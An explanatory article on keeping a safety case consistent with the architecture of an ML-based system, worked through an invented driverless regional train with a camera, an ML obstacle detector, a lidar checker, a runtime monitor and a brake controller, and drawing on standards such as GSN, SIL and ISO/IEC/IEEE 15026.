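# Keeping a safety case consistent with the architecture of an AI-based system

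## Safety cases, safety architectures and the AI systems they describe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies write one to persuade someone outside the project, usually a regulator or an independent assessor, before a railway or a reactor goes into service. A safety architecture is the arrangement of components, interfaces and protections intended to make the system safe, together with the safety requirements each component must meet. The safety case is an argument about this architecture, so if the two no longer match, the argument may be sound but not apply to the system in use.

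Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces their conceptual basis to work in the 1990s by Tim Kelly and John McDermid at the University of York and Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at the consultancy Adelard. Both groups drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal argument, and both wanted engineers to build the case along with the system instead of writing it up at the end. In the UK, new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need a safety case before they can enter service. However, Habli and colleagues found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety more than rival approaches such as detailed prescriptive standards, and they take seriously the objection that arguing for safety invites confirmation bias.

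### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The international standard series ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 uses the wider term, which also covers security, reliability and other properties. The current vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines an assurance case roughly as an auditable record that gives a convincing and sound argument for a claim, based on tangible evidence and in a given context. "Sound" is used as in logic, where it means that the conclusion follows from the premises and all the premises are true. Suppose one premise is that a second sensor covers the track, and an engineer removes the sensor. The conclusion still follows from the premises, but that premise is now false. The argument is therefore no longer sound and, read literally, the definition no longer applies, so the project has no assurance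 case.

The definition in the edition it replaced, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), included systematic argumentation, underlying evidence and explicit assumptions, but no such condition. Papers on AI safety cases from before December 2025 use that older wording.

A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. Under the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, it sets limits on some property, and it can also specify how much uncertainty is tolerable, how long the claim applies and under which conditions. An example is "The obstacle detector misses at most 1% of people on the track, in daylight, until the next retraining". "The obstacle detector is reliable" is not a claim in this sense because it sets no limits.

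An *argument* links claims to evidence through reasoning steps. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, gives the example of a product with a power cable. The product is safe if, among other things, its electrical hazard is under control. The hazard is under control if the cable is undamaged, which requires adequate insulation. Each premise becomes the claim of the next step, until a claim needs no further refinement and is supported directly by evidence.

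*Evidence* means test results, analyses, reviews or field data. In ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the part of the series on how to structure a case, an item of evidence consists of an artefact, its scope of applicability, its uncertainty and any assumptions. The scope matters most for keeping a case consistent with a design, because a test report on last year's detector may not apply to the current one.

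An *assumption* is a statement that the argument relies on but does not support. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe an infrared camera that can detect workers only if their body heat shows through their clothing. No other component can guarantee this, so the assumption becomes a restriction on use, in this case on what workers may wear.

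### Protections

Engineers customarily reduce risk in three steps, which Adler and Klaes take from the machinery standard EN ISO 12100. They first design the hazard out, then add technical protections against what remains, and only then warn the user. Designing the hazard out often makes an autonomous system much less useful. For example, a train that never exceeded walking pace would hardly need obstacle detection, but few passengers would ride it. Autonomous systems therefore rely on technical protections.

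*Redundancy* means doing the same job in more than one way. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) propose two sensing channels for a driverless freight train, with a voter that decides "to the safe side". The voter reports an obstacle if either channel indicates one, and if both do, it uses the shorter of the two distances. The benefit depends on the channels failing independently, which Gleirscher and colleagues want engineers to verify with a statistical test. However, a false alarm from either channel is enough to stop the train.

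A *checker* tests or overrides the output of another component to prevent harm. A *runtime monitor* detects during operation that conditions or behaviour have left the range that the safety argument covers, for example because the camera is delivering images unlike any in the training data. When one of these protections triggers, the system enters its *fallback state*, which for a train is normally standstill. However, Adler and Klaes point out that a shutdown in the wrong situation can itself be critical. A train halting in a smoke-filled tunnel would be an example.

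### Machine learning and the operating conditions

An *ML component* is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training data and not from explicit rules. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a track detector from safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains. The detector takes a camera image and labels each pixel 1 if it belongs to the track and 0 if it does not. Training fitted a large number of parameters to labelled images, and those parameters, rather than a written description of a track, determine what the detector does. Developers therefore cannot guarantee that it will behave as intended in every situation.

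Retraining can change an ML component's behaviour without changing its name, its interfaces or its box in the architecture diagram, so comparing a safety case with the design may not reveal the change.

Nobody can test such a component in every situation, so engineers have to define the conditions in which the system is designed to operate, called its *operational design domain* (ODD). According to Fraunhofer IKS's *safe.trAIn*, the ODD of a driverless regional train covers the people and other systems that interact with the train, as well as operational, climate and weather conditions. A test score obtained outside the ODD, or in only a small part of it, is much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

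### The example: a simplified driverless train

A regional train runs with no driver or other staff on board. It has to brake for people on the track, and for objects such as fallen trees or cars that could injure its passengers in a collision. Its architecture, which is invented and deliberately simple, has five components.

| Component | Input | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | View of the track ahead | Supplies images to the detector and the monitor |
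| ML obstacle detector | Camera images | Signals people and heavy obstacles on the track |
| Lidar-based checker | Distances measured with laser pulses (lidar) | Signals solid objects in the train's path, using hand-written rules |
| Runtime monitor | Camera images | Signals images that are unfamiliar compared with the training data |
| Brake controller | Signals from the detector, checker and monitor | Brings the train to a standstill if any of the three signals arrives |

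The lidar device is part of the checker here. The checker also works as a redundant channel because its signal can stop the train regardless of the detector's output.

Real designs are more complex. The architecture behind this sketch, shown in Zeller's (2025) *safe.trAIn*, has two AI-based object detectors, a non-AI one, a track detector, localisation against a map, a fusion stage that combines the results, and various monitors. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain sensor set* has 26 sensors, including seven colour cameras, six lidars and three radars. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, note that existing rail safety standards do not yet address how to develop and assure ML models, beyond an abstract description in one annex. Their own project left several AI-specific concerns open.

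### How safe is safe enough

Regional trains rarely meet obstacles, so Zeller counts failures per encounter. The measure is the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that a safety function fails when it is needed. For obstacle detection, safe.trAIn treats it as

PFD = 1 − recall, where recall = TP / (TP + FN).

TP is the number of obstacles the system detects and FN the number it misses. A system that misses 5 obstacles in 500 test encounters has a recall of 99% and an estimated PFD of 1%, which is the project's target, based on a comparison with human drivers. The formula does not include false alarms, so a detector that signalled an obstacle in every image would have a PFD of zero, even though the train could not run.

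Conventional safety standards use a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4 to grade how dependable a safety function has to be. Engineers derive the level from the risk if the function fails, and the level determines which safety measures they should apply. At SIL 4, the target is between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned classifiers at between one in ten and one in a thousand for common tasks, even after many of the usual countermeasures. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that a single ML-based channel cannot reach SIL 3 without redundancy.

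Those estimates are from 2022 and 2023, and a newer detector may well do better, but somebody would still have to demonstrate it. To show with 95% confidence that a component fails at most once in 10,000 demands, a team needs about 30,000 independent, representative test encounters without a single miss. The SIL numbers are also an awkward fit for software. Adler and Klaes explain that the standards use these numbers only for random hardware faults, class every software fault as systematic, and give no metric for how well the measures against systematic faults work. A safety case for the train therefore has to argue from the whole arrangement, including the checker and brakes, rather than just quote a level for the detector.

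### A small argument in GSN

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for such arguments, originated at York in the early 1990s. Its reference document is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A goal is a rectangle containing a claim, a strategy is a parallelogram describing how lower goals support a higher one, and a solution is a circle referring to an item of evidence. There are only two kinds of link, "SupportedBy" for the reasoning and "InContextOf" for attaching context, assumptions and justifications. The links may not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself.

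Part of the argument for the train might contain these elements:

- Goal G1: Within its ODD, the train brakes for people and heavy obstacles on the track, with a PFD of at most 1%.
- Context C1: The ODD specification.
- Justification J1: The 1% figure matches the performance of a human driver.
- Strategy S1: Argue over the two detection channels and the braking response.
- Assumption A1: The detector and the checker miss obstacles independently of each other.
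- Goal G2: The ML obstacle detector stays within its permitted miss rate. Solution Sn1: recall test report for detector version 4.
- Goal G3: The lidar-based checker stays within its permitted miss rate. Solution Sn2: report on trials with obstacles on a test track.
- Goal G4: The brake controller stops the train whenever either channel signals an obstacle. Solution Sn3: brake controller test report.

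G1 is at the top, with C1 and J1 beside it. SupportedBy links run from G1 down to S1, which has A1 beside it, and from S1 to G2, G3 and G4, each of which ends in its own solution. The diagram represents the claim that if G2, G3 and G4 are true, and A1 holds, then G1 is true.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument. But with GSN, readers can see clearly where to challenge the argument. A1 is the obvious place, since thick fog can degrade a camera and a lidar at the same time.

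The other common notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which originated at Adelard and expresses much the same content in differently shaped diagrams. ISO/IEC/IEEE compares its own terms with those of both notations but does not require either.

### A working test of agreement

A safety case agrees with a design if three things are true:

1. Every claim about the design refers to something in the current design.
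2. Every protection the design relies on has a claim to support it.
3. Every piece of evidence comes from the current version.

The GSN fragment is already incomplete. The designers rely on the runtime monitor to catch unfamiliar images, but no goal mentions it. Nobody has argued that the monitor works, and no claim would become false if a later release dropped it. A reviewer would have to compare the diagram with the list of components to find the gap, because nothing in the diagram looks unfinished.

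Other changes can also make the safety case inconsistent with the system. If the operator swaps the lidar for a radar, G3 is a claim about a component the system no longer has. If the developers retrain the detector and release version 5, every goal still refers to a component in the system, but Sn1 is a report on version 4.

The test is a working tool and not part of any standard, but its elements are in ISO/IEC/IEEE, under which context entries can identify the system's components, each item of evidence has a scope, and the case needs maintenance whenever the design, the operating environment or the use changes. Passing the test shows only that the case is consistent with the system, so a case could match the train exactly and still rest on A1 when A1 is false.

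"Current version" means the current version of whatever the evidence is about, so retraining the detector doesn't put a test of the brake controller alone out of date. A trial of the complete train is about all five components, so a new version of any one of them puts that trial out of date.

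## Why the safety argument and the architecture fail to match

The GSN fragment for the train leaves out the camera as well as the runtime monitor, although the detector can only be as good as the images it receives. A competent engineer could easily make these omissions, because safety engineers divide an argument by what could go wrong, while designers divide a system into parts that a team can build, buy and replace separately. These divisions rarely match, and machine learning makes the mismatch worse.

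### Claims run across components

A safety claim usually starts from a hazard, such as hitting a person, and preventing it usually takes more than one component. The table maps four claims about the train to its five components. An x means that a change to the component could make the claim false. The figures are invented, but *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists avoiding unjustified emergency braking as a typical safety goal for driverless trains.

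| Claim | Camera | ML obstacle detector | Lidar-based checker | Runtime monitor | Brake controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time: braking starts within 1 second of an obstacle coming into range | x | x | x | | x |
| Unfamiliar images: the train stops if camera images are unlike the detector's training data | x | x | | x | x |
| Needless stops: at most one unjustified emergency stop per 10,000 km | x | x | x | x | x |
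| Brake response: the brake controller orders a full stop whenever a signal arrives | | | | | x |

Only the claim about brake response depends on a single component. The detector affects the claim about unfamiliar images because the monitor compares each image with the detector's training data. If the developers retrain the detector on a new set of images without tunnels, tunnels become unfamiliar, but the monitor will keep accepting them until someone updates it too.

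Reaction time is the sum of the time each component takes. If the camera needs 0.1 seconds, the detector 0.4 and the brake controller 0.4, the total is 0.9 seconds. Version 5 of the detector misses fewer people but needs 0.6 seconds per image, so the total rises to 1.1 seconds and the claim becomes false. This happens even though the camera and brake controller are unchanged and the detector has passed its recall test with a better score than before.

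Björnander, Land and colleagues, in *A Method to Formally Evaluate Safety Case Arguments*, call the safety case and the architecture "orthogonal", because one element of the argument might correspond to many elements of the design and vice versa. In their example, an airbag has to inflate within 50 milliseconds of a sensor detecting a collision. To check this, they add up the reaction times along each path from a pressure sensor to an inflator and take the largest total.

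Engineers notice the mismatch when a component changes and nobody can look up which claims to reopen. For the train, replacing the checker means reopening two of the four claims, and replacing the brake controller means reopening all four. The GSN fragment has one goal for each of three of the five components, so an engineer relying on it would reopen only one claim in each case.

### Teams and suppliers work apart

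Different people usually maintain the rows and the columns of such a table. Perception engineers choose the detector, a supplier may train it, another company labels the images, and a safety engineer writes the argument, often after the others have finished.

For *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 people from three carmakers, one supplier and one annotation company in seven group sessions between December 2021 and April 2022. They chose group interviews because they did not expect any one person to know all of perception software, data science, machine learning, requirements and safety. They found that carmakers struggled to tell suppliers what data and labels they needed, partly because the industry lacked effective metrics for data quality.

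In a further analysis of the same interviews, 17 of the 19 participants discussed breaking requirements down into smaller ones. One could estimate from a function's requirements how accurate the perception had to be, but not how precise the labels had to be. Label precision depended on how the software worked, so the developers had to translate the requirement again, and some information was lost. Another participant reviewed safety arguments with the suppliers who wrote them before integrating them into the case for the whole vehicle. The participant still had to take the integrity of satellite positioning on trust, because no supplier had ever produced a study supporting it.

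In a separate study, researchers interviewed ten people from industry and research about how they specify training data and runtime monitors for safety-critical software, and grouped the answers into 17 challenge themes. Several interviewees could see only the inputs and outputs of an ML component. One said the supplier did not want to disclose the details for commercial reasons. Without those details, a team has trouble working out how the component might fail, and therefore what a monitor should detect.

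The same researchers later mapped these challenges to *architecture views*, which describe one system from different sides, such as its data pipeline or its safety functions. They propose that if the choice of training data affects what a monitor must check, an explicit rule should connect the data pipeline view to the monitor view. Five of the six requirements experts they surveyed agreed on the need to trace monitors to high-level safety requirements. The mapping relies on the researchers' judgement, and they did not test it on a project.

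*Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026), the most recent of these studies, looks at what happens over time. It draws on interviews with 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. *Requirements debt* is a backlog of outdated, incomplete or inconsistent requirements that makes later work harder. Saeeda and Abraham describe "semantic drift", in which a retrained system no longer does what its documents describe. They also report that companies often change an architecture before revising the formal requirements, and that hazard analyses and evidence then lag further behind. They blame fragmented ownership, late communication and the speed of retraining more than negligence.

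That account fits the train well, but the evidence for it is weaker than the long list of debts suggests. Saeeda and Abraham did not measure any debt, and the quotation they give with their finding about architectures is a chief executive's opinion that architectures should become more adaptive, which is a different claim. All of these studies record what people report, mostly about cars, and none compared an actual safety case with the design it describes. They therefore offer plausible reasons for a mismatch but no estimate of how common it is.

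The mismatch is usually an ordinary discrepancy between documents. For example, the safety case describes a two-megapixel camera, the supplier's datasheet describes an eight-megapixel one, and neither author knew about the other document.

### Learned behaviour has no place of its own in the design

Better communication would help the train's engineers match each claim about the checker to one of its hand-written rules, but the detector has no such rules. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) compares neural networks with the objectives of DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and identifies three problems. Thomas and Conrad apply these problems to driverless trains because the rail software standard makes similar demands.

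The *traceability issue* is that nobody can link a network's parameters to particular requirements. If the checker ignores objects less than 30 cm high, an engineer can point to the line of code that does this and to the requirement not to brake for litter. In the detector, however, training determines many numerical weights together, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map the values of these weights to specific functions.

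The *coverage issue* is how developers know that they have tested enough. Conventional standards require tests for every requirement and a measurement of how much of the code those tests execute. If no test reaches a branch of the checker's code, either a test is missing or the code does something nobody asked for. A network's code is a simple sequence of arithmetic that runs in much the same way for every image. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that a single random input achieved 100% code coverage. For the train, one picture of an empty track could therefore achieve full coverage without testing whether the detector recognises people. Measuring coverage of requirements doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can list the requirements that the weights express.

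The *verification issue* is that reviewers cannot read the weights and judge whether they are accurate and consistent, as they would with a written specification. Tests on data sets can only partly make up for this.

Dmitriev and colleagues do find a way to comply with DO-178C. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, for which the standard has no objectives at Level D, one step above software whose failure has no effect on safety. This exemption would not help with a detector whose failure could kill someone. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025), which builds on their work, is still about Level D.

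Their analysis also treats the whole network as one component with no internal architecture. This is reasonable as software design but awkward for a safety argument, which may need separate claims about detecting people in daylight, at night and in snow. The whole network is used in all these conditions, so retraining it to improve the night-time results means the daylight claim must be checked again.

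Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the ODD into many small sets of conditions, called *micro-ODDs*, and checking the training data and test results for each one. Each claim then has its own evidence, even though no component is dedicated to it. They also propose using explainability methods to find the parts of the network that are active in each micro-ODD, which would restore some traceability, but they present no results. Neither step solves the code coverage problem.

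All of this assumes that somebody has specified what the detector should do. *Safe AI* (2022) defines the *semantic gap* as the discrepancy between a system's intended and specified functionality. The gap has three causes: the complexity of the operating environment, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgement. The third cause arises, for example, when a detector takes over from a human driver, who could be told to watch for people on the track without needing a definition of a person.

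*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that the car safety standard ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification for every component, but rules can only partly define a category such as "pedestrian", so developers supply examples instead. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that these examples can be inconsistent. One annotator might label only the metal rails as track and another the entire track structure, which leaves the training data with two definitions of "track". *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) still counts the specification of traceable safety requirements among the most significant challenges for ML components.

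The semantic gap can remain even if the safety case and the architecture agree, because both may describe a specified function that differs from the intended one. Suppose the detector ignores a person lying across the rails. It has passed every test, no requirement mentions people lying down, and no training image shows one. The developers can argue that this isn't a bug because the detector meets its specification, while everyone else can argue that it is one because the detector is obviously unsafe.

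### Arguments ordered by stage or weakness

Much of an ML component's behaviour comes from its data and training, so AI safety arguments are often organised around them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) follows the stages of ML development, while Schnitzer and colleagues organise the argument by type of weakness, such as inaccurate labels. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) combines the V-model, the customary sequence from requirements through design to testing, with 5M1E, a manufacturing checklist that stands for man, machine, material, method, measurement and environment.

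Much of the safety argument has no counterpart in the architecture because it must also cover problems such as labelling errors, which occur long before the train runs and don't appear in a component diagram. Thomas and Conrad describe five pillars of the safe.trAIn project's safety strategy: tailored processes, redundancy, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, testing, and monitoring in operation. Of these, only redundancy and monitoring would appear in an architecture diagram.

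Suppose the train's safety case has a branch called "Data collection", containing the claim that the training images represent the whole ODD. The operator then buys a different detector, which its supplier trained on other images. Every statement in the branch remains true, because the old images still represent the ODD and the report about them is still correct, but the branch no longer supports any claim about the train. An engineer who searches the safety case for "detector" may not find the branch, because its text is about images and labels and doesn't mention the component trained on them.

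### Should the argument mirror the parts list?

An obvious remedy is to structure the safety case like the architecture, with one branch per component and one team responsible for each branch. In *Architectural Considerations in the Certification of Modular Systems*, Bate and Kelly give good reasons for moving toward this structure in aircraft computers that run many functions and allow many configurations. A single argument about one fixed configuration would need replacing whenever the configuration changed, whereas a separate argument for each component could limit the effects of a change.

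But Bate and Kelly regard safety as a property of the whole system, so they don't think adding up the component arguments is enough. They note the widespread view that components failing independently pose relatively low risks. Combined effects need modules of their own. They give the example of a failed processor that "babbles" over a shared data connection and disturbs another processor. The designers intended the connection but not the interference, and an argument about either processor alone could easily leave it out.

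The same could happen on the train if the camera and the checker shared a network. A faulty camera could flood the network with data and delay the checker's signal to the brake controller by three seconds. In a safety case with one branch per component, every branch could still be true. The camera fails no more often than its specification permits, the checker sends its signal promptly, and the brake controller reacts as soon as the signal arrives. The network isn't on the list of five components, so nobody has made a claim about it. Fog is a similar problem because it affects the camera and the lidar together, so it doesn't belong in the branch for either.

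This is a convincing objection to giving the argument and the architecture the same structure, but not to keeping them consistent. Consistency only requires that claims refer to the current design, that every protection has a claim, and that the evidence is up to date. A safety case organised by hazard can meet all three conditions. A case with five branches, one per component, fails the third if the detector's branch relies on a test of the previous version.

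*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sketches a safety case divided by the losses that stakeholders would find unacceptable, rather than by the system's components. The argument can still be traced to a description of the system and to the hazard analysis, which uses STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to consider unsafe interactions as well as failed parts. The paper argues that these links make changes more practical to manage, though its example is generic and not drawn from a project that has undergone real changes.

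The structure of the argument still affects how much work it takes to keep the case consistent. The train's designers could allow the detector 0.5 seconds and give every other component its own time limit. If a new detector met its limit, the reaction-time claim would still hold, and nobody would need to measure the whole chain again. But this only works if the components don't slow each other down, which they might do on a shared network.

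## Developing the argument and the design together

A 0.5-second limit for the detector is useful only if the train's designers set it before choosing a detector. If nobody works out the reaction-time claim until the train is complete, the team may have to replace a component or argue that slower braking is acceptable. A team can write the safety argument after the design, in stages alongside it, or slightly ahead of it, using gaps in the argument to help decide what to build.

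### Writing the argument last

Developers traditionally left the safety case until they had built and tested the system, because they saw certification as a final hurdle. Kelly, Bate and colleagues describe two problems with this in *Building a Preliminary Safety Case*. The team may discover a shortfall that needs a lot of rework, as happened with a plant at the Sellafield nuclear site. The engineers may also have forgotten why they included a protection or what they assumed in an analysis. Suppose the train has a lidar because the detector misses too many people at night, but nobody recorded this reason. Someone looking for savings could replace the lidar with a second camera without realising that this undermines the argument.

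Hawkins (2025) writes in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that writing the case late also puts its authors under pressure to show that the finished system is safe, which makes confirmation bias more likely. Hawkins cites the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss, and described the actual one as riddled with errors and virtually worthless as a safety tool.

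Hobbs, Joyce and Diemert (2024), in *Driving the Development Process from the Safety Case*, object to treating the safety case as the "wrapping up" of the safety process. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Safety Argumentation Lifecycle for Automated Vehicles*, report that Hobbs and colleagues also argue that a team that gathers evidence before formulating its argument tends to fit the argument to that evidence, and that this bias has already led to severe incidents.

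Suppose the train's developers have a large set of test images, nearly all taken in daylight. If they start from the images, they will probably write "The detector finds 99% of people in daylight", attach the test report and stop there. If they start from the claim that the train brakes for people throughout its ODD, they also have to write a claim about night-time, and its lack of evidence will be obvious.

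Late safety cases are not universal, however. Habli and colleagues reject criticism that presumes teams only ever write them at the end of development.

### Writing it in stages

The UK defence standard 00-55 requires at least three versions of a software safety case, and Kelly and colleagues recommend this approach more generally:

- The *preliminary* version follows the definition and review of the system requirements. There is usually no detailed design yet, so it sets out the scope, the main hazards, the safety requirements and the evidence the team intends to collect. For the train, it might contain goal G1, the ODD specification and a plan for recall tests.
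- The *interim* version follows the initial design and the first validation work. It might describe the train's five components and give early results for the detector.
- The *operational* version comes just before the system enters service and contains the complete evidence, including test reports on the versions installed in the train.

A preliminary safety case lets a customer or regulator object to the argument while it is still easy to change. Kelly and colleagues prepared one for an aircraft engine controller that used several processors on a shared data connection instead of one central computer. The design was new, so they expected close scrutiny. Their argument allowed the controller one failure per million flight hours, as its share of a total of roughly one aircraft loss per 100,000 flight hours from all engine failures. It also included a claim that the processors would always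 have enough capacity. Project teams often misjudge how much capacity they will need and have to rework the system later, so the designers chose an architecture that made it easy to add processing units.

Defence projects can also use a staged case to compare options. Under guidance from MOD, the British defence ministry, the case for a major investment decision should set out the safety strengths and weaknesses of the recommended option.

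Issuing a safety case in stages doesn't keep the argument consistent with the design between milestones. If the team issues the interim version in March and changes the camera in April, the case describes the old camera until someone revises it.

### Using the argument to choose the design

*Assurance Based Development of Critical Systems* (Graydon, Knight and Strunk, 2007) proposes a closer connection, called *assurance-based development*. Developers build the system and its assurance case together, and choose the technology for each component according to what the case must show about it. They can then reserve expensive techniques, such as mathematical proof that software meets its specification, for the components that need them. On the train, the brake controller would be a good candidate, since all four claims in the earlier table depend on it.

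The idea goes back at least to Strunk and Knight's *The essential synthesis of problem frames and assurance cases* (2006). Loba and colleagues take from it the principle that the system and the argument must be developed jointly, not just in parallel. If two teams work in parallel, the safety case could describe a slightly different train from the one that was built.

The architecture must be able to supply evidence for the safety claims, and developers must refine those claims as they make architectural choices. The team therefore uses unsupported claims as a criterion for choosing between designs. For each candidate, the team asks which claims it would have to add and whether it could obtain evidence for them. A design that would work well can still fail this test if nobody knows how to show that it would.

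Graydon and Knight's *Software Process Synthesis in Assurance Based Development* extends the approach to choosing a development process. Developers write a second argument, the "success argument", for why they expect the development itself to succeed.

In Hawkins's more detailed procedure, developers stop after each level of the argument to look for challenges, meaning reasons why a claim might be false or inadequately supported. They respond to these challenges before breaking the claims down further. They can rebut a challenge, change the system or the argument, argue that there is good reason for confidence, rely on measures taken in operation, or add monitoring.

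Hawkins applies this to an insulin pump and finds five challenges. One is that the design document may not describe the pump as manufactured, which is the same kind of mismatch as a safety case for the wrong camera. Hawkins responds by citing the engineers' qualifications, document reviews and document management. This evidence is rather indirect, since a company could do all of these well and still have an error in the document. Comparing a pump from the production line with the document would be better evidence.

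Another challenge is evidence of allergic reactions to the pump's materials, which adds a hazard and a claim. But none of the five challenges changes the pump itself, so the example shows how to improve an argument more than a design. Hawkins plans to validate the method on more complex systems.

### One round on the train

Suppose the train initially has only a camera, an ML obstacle detector and a brake controller. G1 requires a PFD of at most 1%, and the preliminary argument supports this with a claim that the detector misses at most 1% of obstacles. In the first test, the detector misses 60 obstacles in 2,000 encounters, or 3%. (All figures in this example are invented, and it ignores brake failures.)

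The claim about the detector is now false and G1 has no support. A second channel would restore that support if it found at least two-thirds of the obstacles that the detector misses, because this would reduce the share of missed obstacles from 3% to at most 1%. The team uses the two-thirds threshold to compare three options.

| Option | Claim it would need | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the detector | The detector misses at most 1% of obstacles | Repeat the recall test | Misses 2% |
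| Add a second ML detector using the same camera | It finds at least two-thirds of the obstacles the first one misses | Run it on the 60 missed encounters | Finds 25 |
| Add a lidar-based checker | It finds at least two-thirds of the obstacles the detector misses | Restage the 60 encounters on a test track | Finds 51 |

Only the checker meets the criterion. Together, the two channels miss 9 obstacles in 2,000, or 0.45%. The team no longer needs assumption A1, that the channels fail independently, because it has measured how often they fail together. But the result applies only to this version of the detector. A retrained detector would miss different obstacles, so the team would have to identify those and test the checker on them.

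Adding the checker also changes other parts of the argument:

- The brake controller now has to respond to either of two signals, so a test report covering only the detector's signal is out of date.
- The reaction-time claim has to cover the path from the lidar to the brakes.
- The claim about needless stops has to include false alarms from the checker.

Suppose the checker stops the train for cardboard boxes and plastic bags. Its developers add a rule to ignore anything less than 30 cm high, which ends the needless stops. But a person lying across the rails may also be less than 30 cm high. If the detector's training images include nobody lying down, both channels could miss the same person. None of the 60 encounters involved someone lying down, so the 0.45% figure doesn't cover this case. The team has to reopen G1. They might lower the height limit and accept more needless stops, or look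 for another way to distinguish people from boxes.

The checker was added because a claim was missing, so it has had a claim since it entered the design, unlike the runtime monitor in the earlier GSN fragment.

### A lifecycle for the argument

Loba and colleagues reviewed published development processes and found that many show the safety argument as a product of the final steps. They criticise, for example, the overview diagrams in AMLAS and in *An Agile Approach to Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (Kaiser, Soden and colleagues, 2025). They acknowledge that the accompanying texts often describe a more gradual process, but an engineer who follows only the diagram will start the argument too late.

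They derive seven requirements for a better process, which should:

1. show the argument evolving during design and development;
2. show it becoming more specific to the system and its operating context;
3. include monitoring and updates to keep it valid after deployment;
4. show it maturing through successive revisions;
5. make clear, in any joint diagram, that the argument and the system's development influence each other;
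6. make it easier to reuse parts of the argument in later projects;
7. start from content and a structure that reflect the state of the art.

Their own lifecycle has three phases. In *baselining*, the team adopts an argument framework that isn't tied to any particular ODD. In *evolution*, it fills in the framework's placeholders, removes irrelevant parts and adds missing ones. For the train, it might remove a branch about handing control to a driver and add a claim about people lying on the track. *Conservation* begins at deployment. The team checks the claims against field data, for example by attaching measurements with thresholds to them, and revises the argument if a measurement crosses its threshold.

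Development supplies evidence for the argument, and gaps in the argument can lead the team to improve its tools, methods and tests. Loba and colleagues mostly discuss such changes to the development process, but in assurance-based development a gap can also lead the team to change the architecture, as it did on the train. Loba and colleagues report no trial of their proposed lifecycle.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* also spreads the argument across the system's life, but is more specific about what the argument should contain. It uses Assurance 2.0, an extension of CAE by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that adds *defeaters*, explicit reasons to doubt a claim. The team has to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

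The framework divides the case into requirements engineering, verification and validation, and post-deployment, and applies the 5M1E checklist in each phase. Its developers found that drawing diagrams during development takes a lot of time, especially when something changes, so they provide Excel templates that software can later turn into diagrams.

A team could combine the two proposals by using such a template as the baseline in Loba and colleagues' lifecycle. A checklist helps the team find forgotten topics, such as who labelled the night-time images. It helps less with choosing between a lidar and a second camera-based detector, because the team has to compare the arguments each would lead to.

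### The costs of starting early

A team that starts the argument early will probably rewrite it several times. Adding one component to the train affected the claims about missed obstacles, brake response, reaction time and needless stops, and a real safety case could have hundreds of claims. The work also takes unusual skills. Loba and colleagues want "argumentation architects" who understand safety analysis and methods of argument and can get the various groups to work together.

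The target may change. Thomas and Conrad recommend developing the safety case for a driverless train in parallel with the design and using it to choose between architectures. But they describe an unresolved debate about how well human drivers detect obstacles. One analysis they cite found that, even in good visibility, drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions. If regulators therefore relaxed the 1% target, a detector that missed 3% of obstacles might not need a checker, and the team would have bought a lidar to satisfy a claim that no longer applied. Hall and Rapanotti, in *Assurance-driven design in Problem Oriented Engineering*, associate such over-engineering with assurance after the fact, but an early argument with the wrong target can also cause it.

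It is hard to say whether the benefits outweigh these costs. Hobbs and colleagues used safety cases to shape requirements, architectures and testing in the automotive, aerospace, energy, nuclear and rail industries, and they report benefits from starting early. Their experience is useful, but they advocate the method, and their evidence isn't a controlled comparison with projects that started late.

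Another risk is that engineers will choose a design because it is easy to argue for, even if another would be safer. Suppose the second ML detector had found 55 of the 60 missed obstacles and the lidar-based checker only 45. Both would have met the criterion of 40, but the train would have missed 5 obstacles with the ML detector and 15 with the checker. The team might still prefer the checker because a reviewer can read its rules.

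That preference may be reasonable, because the rules give the reviewer some idea of what the checker will do outside the 60 encounters, while the second detector's score may not hold in new situations. The team couldn't tell whether it was choosing the safer train or just the easier safety case until it found out how well the 60 encounters represent the ODD.

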